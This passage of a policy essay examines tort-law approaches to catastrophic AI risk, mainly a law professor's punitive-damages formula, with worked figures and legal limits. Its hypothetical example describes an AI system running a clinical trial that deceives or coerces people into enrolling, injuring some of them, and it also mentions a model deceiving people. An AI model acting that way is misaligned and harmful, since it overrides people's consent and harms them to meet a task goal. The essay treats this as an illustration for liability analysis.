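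But those payments only make up for the injuries. The woman with liver damage needs her award for hospital bills and lost wages, so nothing is left over to pay her for the risk of extinction. Even if the fund divided the whole $200 million among the 8 billion people exposed to that risk, each would get 2.5 cents instead of the $10 they should get at the rate used earlier.

The fund might still reduce the larger risk. For example, regulators could learn from its claims records that a model was deceiving people, and take it off the market. But the fund might also increase that risk, because injured people are among those with the strongest reasons to demand more caution, and some may stop campaigning once they have been paid.

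Developers would do better to defend the package by its benefits. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If AI medicine saved 100,000 lives a year, the package would, on average, save more people than it killed. Counting everyone who would otherwise be born later would make the case much harder to make. Either way, the argument would be about as strong without a fund.

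### Charging developers before the disaster

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil, a law professor, starts from the same difficulty. Most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards does little to make developers careful. Weil proposes charging developers earlier through punitive damages, which are payments beyond a victim's actual loss. Courts would award them when an AI system caused a smaller harm that revealed a risk of catastrophe.

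Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and a system willing to deceive people might have done something much worse. Each injured participant would receive punitive damages of:

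S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the participant's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss that courts can compensate. EP measures how closely this kind of injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

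Suppose that training and releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, N is $80 billion. Participants suffer $100 million of harm, half of it because the system deceived them and half because it made ordinary dosing errors. Preventing deception would do much more to prevent a catastrophe, so its EP is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the dosing errors. EA is then 0.5.

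| | Deception | Dosing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $50 million | $50 million |
| EP/EA | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Total punitive damages | $64 billion | $16 billion |
| Punitive damages for a $500,000 injury | $640 million | $160 million |

The developer would owe $80 billion. If spending another $1 billion on precautions would have halved the risk of extinction, it would have saved the developer $40 billion in punitive damages. Without these damages, the developer would have saved nothing by reducing that risk, because nobody would be alive to sue after an extinction. Fixing only the dosing errors would not lower the $80 billion, because the formula would add the errors' share to the awards for deception.

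The calculation assumes that the trial was certain to go noticeably wrong. If the chance had been only 10%, the developer would have expected to pay $8 billion, which is too little. To correct this, the court would have to set CT at the $10 million of harm the developer should have expected, which would make every award ten times larger. Weil defines CT as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did, which would undercharge developers whose failures usually stay hidden.

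### How well would punitive damages work?

Proving N would be very difficult. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate the chance that a model could cause each kind of catastrophe, and the chance that it would do so if it could. A jury would then choose a figure within the range that a reasonable person could have reached before the model's release. But if one expert put the chance of extinction at one in 100 million and another at one in 10,000, N could be anywhere from $800 million to $8 trillion. Juries often put a price on things that are hard to value, such as pain, but they can look at what other juries have awarded, whereas human extinction has no precedent.

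American courts also limit punitive damages, which they normally reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would rarely be constitutional. In the clinical trial example, a limit of nine times the loss would reduce the total from $80 billion to $900 million, or about 1% of what Weil's formula requires. Weil could argue that these damages are a charge for risk rather than a punishment, but to agree, courts would have to accept a major change in the law.

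The injured participants would receive the money, although the charge is based on a risk to everyone. Someone with a $500,000 injury could receive $640 million, while the other 8 billion people exposed to the risk received nothing. A legislature could send most of the money to a public fund instead, as some states do with part of punitive damages awards, but it would have to leave victims enough to make suing worthwhile. Otherwise they might settle privately for a few million dollars, and the developer would escape most of the charge.

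Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures without preventing the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that the formula should give heavy weight to EP, so that developers pay the most for the injuries most closely connected to the catastrophe. That helps only while some injuries still occur. A developer that eliminated all of them but left the risk of extinction unchanged would pay nothing. The method would also fail if no serious sign of trouble came before the catastrophe.

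Even a developer that lost in court might not be able to pay. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard Law School, Weil planned to combine punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow as models become more dangerous. But at a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction, N would be $80 trillion, far more than any insurer could cover. The method therefore works best for small risks of catastrophe, and a regulator would have to stop developers from taking large ones.

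This weakens Weil's argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) against van der Merwe and colleagues, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Still, Weil's proposal gives developers a financial reason to reduce a risk that an ordinary compensation fund would not affect.

It would do so only through deterrence. If the catastrophe happened anyway, none of the $80 billion would compensate the people it killed, because the developer would already have paid the money to the participants in the clinical trial.
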